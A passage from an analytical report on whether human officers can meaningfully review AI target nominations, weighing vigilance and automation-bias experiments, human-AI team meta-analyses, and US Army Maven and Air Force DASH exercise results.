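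These results apply most directly to people who watch raw video or supervise a machine that is usually right. They apply less well to an officer who must answer yes or no to a nomination every 72 seconds, since that officer spends little time waiting for something to happen. The decrement is a reason to let software alert analysts to interesting video. It is also a reason to doubt that a command would keep the same protection against error if its officers supervised the machine instead of approving each nomination. They would no longer have to make decisions too fast, but supervision is too dull to hold their attention.

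A crew that expects an attack may stay more alert than laboratory participants, who have little at stake. Commands can also rotate watchers every half hour, but that requires more people, and the reason for adopting supervision may have been to reduce staffing.

### Drones per operator

The capacity condition limits how many drones one person can manage. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) estimates it by dividing the time a robot works usefully after an order by the time a person must spend on that robot. If a robot works for ten minutes and needs one minute of attention, one person can keep about ten robots working.

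They tested the formula with simulated robots that searched mazes. In one series, groups of eight people raced for prize money, each with 18 robots available. Participants kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles. In mazes with fewer obstacles, they kept 9.1 of the path-planning robots active. Making one type of robot five times as fast reduced the number a person could keep active from 4.4 to 1.6, because each robot ran into trouble sooner. The number of robots a person can manage therefore depends partly on the robots and their surroundings.

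A drone that needs help may also have to wait for it, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell added this delay to the formula:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

NT is the time a drone can safely go without attention, IT is the time the operator spends on it, and WT is the time the drone waits. With ten minutes of NT, one minute of IT and no waiting, the formula gives 11 drones. Two minutes of waiting reduce this to 4.3.

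In an experiment to measure how long drones wait for an operator's attention, 12 people supervised four simulated drones on strikes against air defences. Nine of them were officers or members of a reserve officer training programme. On the busier runs, counting this waiting time reduced the number of drones one operator was predicted to handle by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Most of the waiting came from problems the operators had overlooked. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when a drone waited while the operator dealt with another.

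In the version with the most automation, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. This version still had the 36% reduction, because operators sometimes did not notice that a drone's mission plan needed changing. Another version recommended schedule changes to spread out the operator's work, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are weak evidence. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues did is better supported, since it does not depend on comparing such small groups.

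Estimates of how many drones one person can handle vary mostly with what the person has to do. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed earlier studies, whose estimates ranged from one or two drones, when the operator handled both navigation and cameras, to 12 cruise missiles that flew themselves. In the missile study, 42 US Navy personnel redirected eight, 12 or 16 missiles to urgent targets, and their performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly at 16. The review also found conflicting evidence on whether operators should have to approve the software's plans or only be able to veto them. One team reported that operators of up to four drones did better when their approval was required, while earlier work by Cummings and Mitchell had found that a veto arrangement could improve performance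 in scheduling and carrying out tasks.

Researchers still disagree about whether fan-out estimates are too high or too low. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the most common formulas overestimate how many robots people manage in practice. They attribute the gap partly to people's own estimates of how long they can leave a robot alone. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. The findings may both be right, because the second comes from mathematics and simulations in which an algorithm scheduled the operator's attention, and real operators are less orderly.

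### One commander and a hundred robots

In a DARPA programme, one person supervised many more vehicles than any of these studies had predicted. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the programme's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground robots through a mock town.

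The commander mostly chose "tactics", such as surveying a building, and software assigned the vehicles and planned their routes. In an Oregon State University announcement, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play and said that one person could not drive so many vehicles individually. On the busiest day for visitors, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift, though some were simulated and they were not all moving at once.

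Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm estimated workload from the readings every five seconds. Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, counted as overload. But the share was 16% during the first 35 minutes of the visitors' shift, when the commander tried to get as many vehicles as possible into the air.

The longest continuous overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, while the communications network was failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders. The number of vehicles probably did not cause it. One commander also recalled feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to assign vehicles and had to pick each one by hand. Automation had let one person supervise more vehicles, but when it failed, the commander had to do some of its work with far too many vehicles to manage individually.

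The workload estimates also have weaknesses. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from an existing model. One commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system. An ordinary officer with a few weeks of training might have found the job much harder.

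The main limitation for the question of reviewing targets is that the organisers used printed tags, similar to square barcodes, to represent civilians, enemy fighters and explosives. A vehicle's software read the tag and looked up what it stood for, and the match could trigger the vehicle's response. The commanders therefore did not have to judge from a few seconds of video whether a figure in a doorway was holding a rifle or a broom. The researchers measured the commanders' workload, but not whether they would have made such judgements correctly.

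## Experiments on accepting and rejecting machine advice

Controlled experiments can show how often a commander would accept a wrong identification, which the Fort Campbell exercise could not. They are the most direct test of the claim that human review of machine recommendations becomes too short or too deferential to change outcomes. But estimates of how often people defer to a machine vary widely, and there is little evidence on whether a heavier workload makes them defer more.

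### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of a task that junior military personnel perform. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They began with five practice rounds, in which they had no time limit and found out whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft and could see only part of it.

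Participants saw a recommendation after most of their answers and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also chose at random whether the recommendation was right, so every adviser, including the extensively tested algorithm, was right only about half the time.

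Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn use this rate to study automation bias, but it includes both people who corrected a mistake and people who gave up a right answer, so it is better evidence of who listens to advice than of automation bias. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

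The human analyst had about as much influence as the algorithm. The human changed more answers than the algorithm when both had been extensively tested, but fewer when both were still in testing. An officer might therefore defer to an analyst's nomination about as much as to one from software. If so, going back to human analysts would not by itself make the officer's review more demanding.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice, because participants could check that advice against a guide to the aircraft. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians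 in 9.0%. According to the paper, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

### Which trials the percentages count

These percentages are easy to misread because they include trials in which the error was impossible. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%, but the advice was right in about half of those 516. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

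The adjusted rates still include participants whose first answer was already wrong. Wrong advice agreed with these participants, so they had no right answer to give up. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the later rounds were about as accurate, cadets gave up roughly 11% of the right answers that the algorithm contradicted, and civilians roughly 35%.

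| Trials counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Civilians who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer, estimated | about 11% | about 35% |

The bottom row is a rough estimate, because participants had no time limit in practice and may have done worse later. But it is the row to compare with experiments that count how often people back down when a machine contradicts them.

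The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice has a more serious problem, because the paper appears to count some cases where cadets agreed with the algorithm as rejections. It reports 229 rejections, but if the advice was correct in half of the 516 trials, cadets received correct advice only about 258 times. They are unlikely to have rejected almost 90% of it. In most of these cases, they had probably already given the right answer and kept it when the algorithm agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The figure is therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion, and it does not support their conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

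### What the cadets' result can support

The result for wrong advice is more reliable, but why the cadets did better is less clear. Civilians scored little better than chance in the practice rounds, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, though five rounds of practice measure skill only roughly. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

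Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and AI may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. Testing this would require comparing cadets before and after the training, or trained cadets with untrained ones. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a little course credit, and one of the paper's three authors works at the academy.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign that cadets matched their trust to the adviser's quality. But that adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to the description. This habit will serve officers well if an army describes its software honestly, but it will lead them to approve more of the software's mistakes if a supplier exaggerates the testing.

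Each participant also judged ten aircraft, one at a time, with no other tasks. The experiment shows that future officers can resist wrong advice when they can see the evidence, but not how they would perform with hundreds of nominations waiting.

### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. In their simulated drone mission, participants saw eight pictures of possible destinations for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each picture marked it as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to recall whether it had been marked as containing enemies or civilians.

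After participants answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion, which was randomly set to agree with theirs half the time. Participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible.

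In the first experiment, 135 people met either a life-sized robot or a projection of it. They reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online and reversed their identification 67.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% after a disagreement, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

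Accuracy could fall below chance because the robot disagreed at random. If people are right 65% of the time, a robot that randomly contradicts them is wrong in 65% of the disagreements. Anyone who routinely defers to it will therefore change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

It is less clear whether the participants behaved foolishly. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.9. Deferring to a more capable partner is reasonable, and they had almost no way to discover that the robot was guessing. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with the people in the first experiment in about eight trials out of 12, compared with six for the random robot. Few people would notice that difference while trying to remember symbols. The study is good evidence that people will follow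 a machine whose accuracy they can't check, but weaker evidence that they would keep following one they had seen fail.

### Why the two results differ

Participants in the drone simulation backed down in about 60% to 70% of disagreements. The comparable figures for aircraft identification were roughly 11% for cadets and 35% for civilians. Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap, since the first drone experiment used a university sample, the second recruited people online, and neither specifically sought people with military training. But the civilians who identified aircraft had no such training either, and they seem to have resisted more often than the drone participants.

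The most plausible explanation is that participants who doubted the algorithm could still check the aircraft by looking for the wing tip or tail in the guide. In the drone simulation, the symbol had already vanished when the robot disagreed, so participants had only an uncertain memory to rely on. Confidence made a difference there too. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for people who reversed it.

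The robot's speech and expressions matter much less. In the online experiment, some participants worked with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box during the mission. When it disagreed with them, they reversed 65.1% of their identifications, compared with 67.9% for participants who worked with the talking humanoid.

If access to the evidence is the reason, an officer who sees only the targeting software's summary is in much the same position as the people in the drone simulation, while one who can open the original video and has time to watch it is closer to the cadets. This is an interpretation, because neither experiment varied access to evidence directly, but it fits the ICRC's concern about merged analyses that an officer can only trust or distrust as a whole.

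### What soldiers say about trusting machines

People who say they distrust machines do not necessarily ignore them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 US military cadets who had worked with a robot or human adviser for three months in command-and-control simulations. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about four million).

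The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share was almost the same for cadets with a robot adviser (20 of 41) and those with a human adviser (ten of 21). When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. Yet one cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others expressed similar doubts.

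The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes are not errors. Some cadets may have found the adviser's reasons persuasive, and being asked the same question three times could itself prompt people to reconsider. The study shows that a familiar machine can influence a lethal choice about as much as a familiar person, at least when no real lives are at stake.

Surveys of officers are limited evidence of how they will behave, because they record stated attitudes. An officer who sincerely wants strict oversight may still approve a wrong nomination late in a shift. Paul Lushenko has studied attitudes to military AI among US cadets, with Robert Sparrow, and more widely in the US military. To find out which features of a system affect trust, he used a conjoint design in one survey, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random. As Kahn and colleagues summarise this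 work, some military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. West Point cadets were similarly cautious in the aircraft study. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more of the civilians agreed than disagreed.

### Earlier experiments with military tasks

Experiments on military decision aids suggest that the form of the advice matters as well as its accuracy. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury gave people a simulated air defence task in which they identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants received status information, such as whether an aircraft was hostile, some received a recommendation about what to do, and some received both. Accurate help of any kind improved performance. When the help was wrong, performance suffered least among people who had received only the status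 information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found something similar in 2007 with a simulated command-and-control task in which participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. The software was right in either 60% or 80% of trials. When it was wrong, it harmed decisions more if it recommended a choice than if it only organised the information. One likely reason is that a person given only information must still work out what to do, and may notice a problem while doing so.

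In 2004, Cummings reported automation bias among people redirecting simulated cruise missiles in flight. They tended to accept the missile the software recommended even when another was a better choice.

Some combat identification devices send a signal to a soldier's transponder and return "unknown" if they get no reply. The soldier could be an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested 24 people with a simulated device of this kind and told half of them how reliable its answers were. Those participants adjusted their decisions to its reliability more appropriately than the others did.

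These experiments were small and used much simpler software than armies have now, but they found that wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information did. That finding is still relevant to the move from sorting data to nominating targets. Project Maven's first software mostly provided the equivalent of status information, while a system that names the target and proposes the weapon gives a recommendation.

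### Whether a heavier load increases deference

The data argument works only if people defer more to machines when they have more to do. The best-known support comes from a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants had to keep a simulated aircraft on course, manage its fuel, and watch an automated system that dealt with engine faults but sometimes missed one. They overlooked many of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and noticed far more when it varied. In a second experiment, participants had only the automated system to watch, and they monitored it well whether or not its reliability varied.

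The load in this case came from several tasks competing for attention. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and later research and concluded that such competition is a condition for complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation. They found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and that practice alone did not remove it. This supports the data argument, because an officer who follows 12 feeds has more competing for attention than one who follows two.

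But the participants in 1993 failed to notice something the automation had missed. Like the vigilance studies, the experiment applies better to people who supervise automation than to officers who must approve or reject each nomination.

The aircraft experiment tests the effect of overload more directly but does not isolate it. Horowitz and Kahn found that, in rounds with an AI adviser, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often when the task was harder. Harder rounds allowed less time, but they also hid an entire feature of the aircraft and always came last. Participants may have changed their answers because they were hurried or tired, which would resemble overload, or because they were sensibly aware that they could see less, which would not.

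*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a computational pathology experiment in which participants made estimates from samples with AI advice, half of them under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, with 280 assessments in each condition. The increase was expected, but it is modest and the comparison is purely descriptive. The result also does not show whether the additional reliance made the estimates worse, and it could have improved them if the software was more accurate than the participants.

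These experiments make it likely that load increases deference to machine advice, especially when people must divide their attention between tasks. They do not reliably show how large the increase would be among trained officers. None tested data volume on its own by giving reviewers more video or more feeds while keeping the number of decisions and the time for each the same. Time pressure is closer to decision tempo or time to impact than to data volume.

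People can also defer heavily to machine advice when they are not overloaded. Participants in the drone simulation had unlimited time and only one target to consider, yet they still reversed their answers in most cases where the robot's answer differed. A command with enough reviewers to spend ten minutes on every nomination could therefore still have weak review if the reviewers saw only the software's conclusion.

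### When a reviewer makes the decision worse

Most of these experiments test whether people accept bad advice. A military considering whether to remove human approval also wants to know how a person and a machine together compare with the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, almost all civilian, that tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means the average was half a standard deviation higher.

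People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23. The loss was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between set options, as a reviewer of nominations does.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. People with the AI's advice reached 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

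This finding gives militaries a reason unrelated to data volume to remove human approval. If software identified rocket launchers more accurately than officers could, requiring an officer's approval might lower average accuracy even if the command considered only ten targets a day. The finding also supports keeping officers involved wherever they have information that the software lacks, such as whether a family has returned to a farmhouse.

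Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether human approval serves its purpose. An officer who wrongly rejects strikes on ten real launchers and stops one attack on a family has made the combined system less accurate, yet many commanders and most lawyers would want that officer approving strikes. The meta-analysis counts these mistakes equally whenever the underlying experiments do. An enemy that disguises its launchers could also make the software much less accurate than it was in tests.

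A newer analysis suggests that the pattern still holds with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find papers, extract the numbers and combine results from 420 papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, which is needed for the comparison most relevant to removing human approval. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

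### Attempts to reduce deference

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people judge AI advice, although an officer who knows why the software chose a target should be better able to spot a mistake. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from explaining the AI's advice or displaying its confidence. The 2026 analysis found that people improved more on their own performance when the AI gave an explanation, but the researchers describe this comparison as exploratory. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to argue that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The review found more promise in designs that make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

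In the combat identification experiment, it helped to tell people how reliable the machine was. But the reliability figure has to hold in the field, and a system tested against one enemy may perform very differently against another. The cadets' response to claims of extensive testing suggests that general assurances are riskier than a specific figure.

Another group of remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, makes people think before they can accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals, and propose testing a compulsory period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Their own results show that asking for an independent judgement first is not enough. Every participant in the drone simulation had committed to an answer before the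 robot gave its advice, and most still abandoned that answer when the advice contradicted it.

An opposing second opinion may help more. In the cadets' moral dilemma, nearly everyone whom the first recommendation had swayed shifted again when the adviser argued the opposite. Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers present competing values together instead of relying on a single prompt. A targeting system could similarly show the best argument that an object is not a target. However, the experiment tested opposing advice only in sequence. Because the dilemma had no right answer, the experiment also can't show that opposing advice makes decisions more accurate.

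Officers and software could also divide the work, with software searching the images for launchers and officers judging whether civilians were nearby, so that nobody repeated a task the machine did better. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis found better results with some division of labour, again in exploratory comparisons.

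The evidence on training is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, but the cadets' low error rate gives some hope that training can help. Experience with failures may work better than warnings about them. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Trainers could therefore plant wrong nominations in practice sessions to teach officers what the software's mistakes look like. The same finding suggests that officers may defer more to targeting software as it improves.

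Most of these remedies also lengthen each review, so a command that adopted them without slowing its decision tempo would need more reviewers.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would have serving targeting officers use realistic software and would vary the three pressures separately. To test data volume, it would double the video and other raw data without changing the number of nominations. To test decision tempo, it would double the number of nominations per hour. To test time to impact, it would shorten the deadline for a single urgent decision.

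Civilian research already uses part of this design. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which each crowdworker faces different kinds of pressure, including time limits and the threat of losing money, while judging whether hotel reviews are genuine. A military version would also need officers who could take extra time to consult the original evidence, because much of the purpose is to learn whether they do so under pressure.

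The officers should be able to leave a nomination undecided, which the aircraft and drone experiments did not allow. The result would weaken the data argument if overloaded officers mostly let nominations lapse, and support it if they mostly approved nominations they had no time to check.

The main result would be the share of wrong nominations that officers approve, alongside the share of correct ones they reject. Wrong nominations should be as uncommon as they would be in a working system. Suppose 10% of the nominations are wrong and 40 officers each review 50 nominations at each level of load. That gives 200 decisions about wrong nominations per level, about enough to detect a rise in the approval rate from 10% to 20%. The experiment would need somewhat more officers, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

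Each officer would finish the hurried version in an hour at 72 seconds per nomination, but the careful version would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each. That length may be one reason researchers prefer to use pictures of aircraft and a ten-second limit.

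## Military exercises with human–machine teams

Unlike most of the laboratory experiments, military exercises involve serving officers and software that a military uses or might buy. The US Army and Air Force have run the best-documented exercises, and both report large savings in time or labour. They publish much more about speed than about errors, so it is harder to learn whether the officers caught the software's mistakes.

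### From a satellite image to a rocket

The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises began in 2020. That summer, at the XVIII Airborne Corps's base in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which excerpts a Bloomberg feature. Soldiers confirmed it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, which destroyed the tank. OODA Loop reported that this was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

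Over later rounds, the corps and at least 21 companies developed the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study, describes how the system processes a target. The software gathers satellite images and highlights possible targets. Intelligence analysts review them, and the system carries a strike request up the chain of command. If a commander approves, a firing unit receives the target, and analysts later examine the damage. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a detected object appears on screen inside a yellow box. The operator selects it and compares nearby weapons by criteria such as time to strike.

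A person still approves the attack, but the software has found the object and helped to match it with a weapon. The project had therefore moved from filtering drone video to recommending targets. Probasco's history suggests that officers' priorities drove this change, whereas under the data argument the cause would be overload. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, wanted to connect intelligence analysis more closely with operations. He found allies in General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps, and Colonel Joseph O'Callaghan, an artillery officer there. They shifted the project's money and attention from intelligence analysis to artillery, displacing the intelligence community's plans for the funds. Kurilla judged their progress by targeting efficiency.

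According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the Pentagon presented Maven as an intelligence tool but intended from the start to speed up the kill chain. If so, the backlog of drone video helped to justify the project but doesn't fully explain it. The officers who turned Maven into a targeting system also wanted to make decisions faster.

### What the Army timed

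In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, it took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, to pass a target digitally to a Marine missile unit. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported a speech in which the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said that by August 2024 the corps could do it in under a minute. Army leaders also said that the 2020 exercise of Project Convergence, a separate series that links sensors and weapons across the services, had cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

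One starting time is 37 times as long as the other, although both come from the same army in the same year. The officers presumably timed different things, so the size of either improvement depends heavily on when they started timing. Neither figure gives the review time, the part that matters most for human approval.

Faster communication could even give officers more time to review a target. Suppose a mobile launcher usually stays in place for 20 minutes. If passing the target to an officer takes 15 minutes, the officer has at most five minutes to decide, but if it takes one minute, the officer has up to 19. A commander can use the saved time for more careful review or for more attacks.

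### Twenty people and two thousand

The corps's best-known result, reported by Probasco, is that its 20-person targeting cell matched the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets in Iraq. Many people regard that earlier cell as the most efficient in US military history, and it "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The two numbers may not count the same thing. Twenty is the size of the corps's cell, while 2,000 seems to include people who supported the earlier cell. A fair count for Maven would include at least some of the people who operate its satellites, maintain its software and label its training images. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Company engineers also worked beside the soldiers during the exercise that Probasco's team attended.

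It is also unclear what "performance" means, because Probasco gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell. She was studying how the Army developed the software, and she deliberately left out operational details. Her team attended one development exercise, in June 2023, and interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system or used it. Army Times turned her claim into a stronger one, that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload" as more than 2,000 staffers, even though the corps was shooting at practice targets while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

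The staff saving is probably still large. Without Maven, soldiers collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets largely by hand, and software should do much of this faster. Even if a fair count for the corps came to 200 people, that would be only a tenth of the earlier staff. This weakens the case for shortening reviews, because a command that saves so many people can assign some of them to review targets. Reviewing 1,000 nominations an hour, at ten minutes each, would take 239 reviewers, about an eighth of the staff that the corps claims to have saved.

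### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco specifies that the goal of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour includes decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them, so it is not a plan to attack 1,000 targets an hour.

If most objects are easy to dismiss, staff have much more time for the rest. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 objects are obvious false alarms, which a person can dismiss in two seconds each. A staff of 20 would then have almost 12 minutes for each of the other 100, or about eight if they worked for only 42 minutes of the hour. A single officer who had to sign only those 100 would have 36 seconds for each, compared with 3.6 seconds for signing all 1,000.

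The reviews would be much shorter if the false alarms looked like real targets, and a two-second dismissal could miss a well-hidden launcher. Probasco did not report that the corps had reached the goal, or how it would judge whether a decision was of high quality. The goal came from commanders who wanted more decisions per hour, and more sensor data alone would not have required it.

### Soldiers' accuracy and Maven's

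Bloomberg's 2024 feature also included a rare public comparison of accuracy. Soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to around 30% in snow.

On these figures, soldiers who used Maven as a filter, looking only at the tanks it had identified and recognising 84% of those, would find about half of all the tanks. Soldiers who examined every image would find more, but they would rarely have time. The comparison does not include false alarms by Maven or the soldiers, such as mistaking a bus for a tank, which are more dangerous to civilians than missed tanks.

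The figures are best treated as historical. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day development cycles, and Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and got the developers to improve it. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the algorithms performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In 2021–22, the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The Army does not appear to have published a newer comparison with soldiers. If soldiers are still more accurate, they have a good chance of improving on Maven's choices, as people did in the civilian experiments when they were better than the AI at the task. If Maven is now more accurate, the argument for requiring soldiers' approval depends more on their having information that Maven lacks.

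### The Air Force's planning sprints

The Air Force's experiments mostly deal with decisions made after someone has identified a target. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies and military programmers have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons. The tools mostly propose ways to carry out a mission, so their mistakes usually produce unworkable plans and only sometimes lead to attacks on the wrong people.

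The first sprint, in April 2025, came closest to target selection. Its software helped determine which actions, from attack to rescue, were "possible, permissible and desirable" for a given object, according to a press release that MilitarySpot reposted. The Air Force claimed that decisions made with the software were seven times as fast as those people made alone, with no more mistakes.

In the second exercise, that July, software had to choose weapons for an identified target. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme behind DASH, said that people produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was 400 times as fast per option. But DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH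 wargame* (2025) reported that Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, said the machines were 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions. Claude's numbers imply about three times as many. The officers may have been describing different tools or timing different steps.

Their accounts of the errors differ too. The official release, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It gives no error rate for people, but reports that about 30% of one tool's recommendations were invalid and that a single correction would have reduced this to under 10%. Claude said that not all of the AI's options were viable. For example, he told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that a tool might propose a weapon with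 an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. An officer could easily miss that mistake, since the weapon would be suitable on a clear day.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person given an hour to read one tool's solutions would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their solutions, so a battle manager would normally look only at the top few, but the Air Force did not report how often those were valid. Even a short list takes time to check. If each of Claude's ten options took two minutes, checking them would take 20 minutes, longer than people took to produce three of their own. In this case, the software produced most of the material that people could not examine, and it would not have needed more sensors to do so.

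### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

The third sprint, in September 2025, compared software with American, British and Canadian operators in planning responses to problems such as a damaged air base or a drifting Navy ship. The operators typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

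This compares the best of several tools with the operators as a group. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund described other advantages the software had. The organisers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could use it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, which makes the sprint a poor test of whether developers had fixed mistakes like the one with the infrared weapon.

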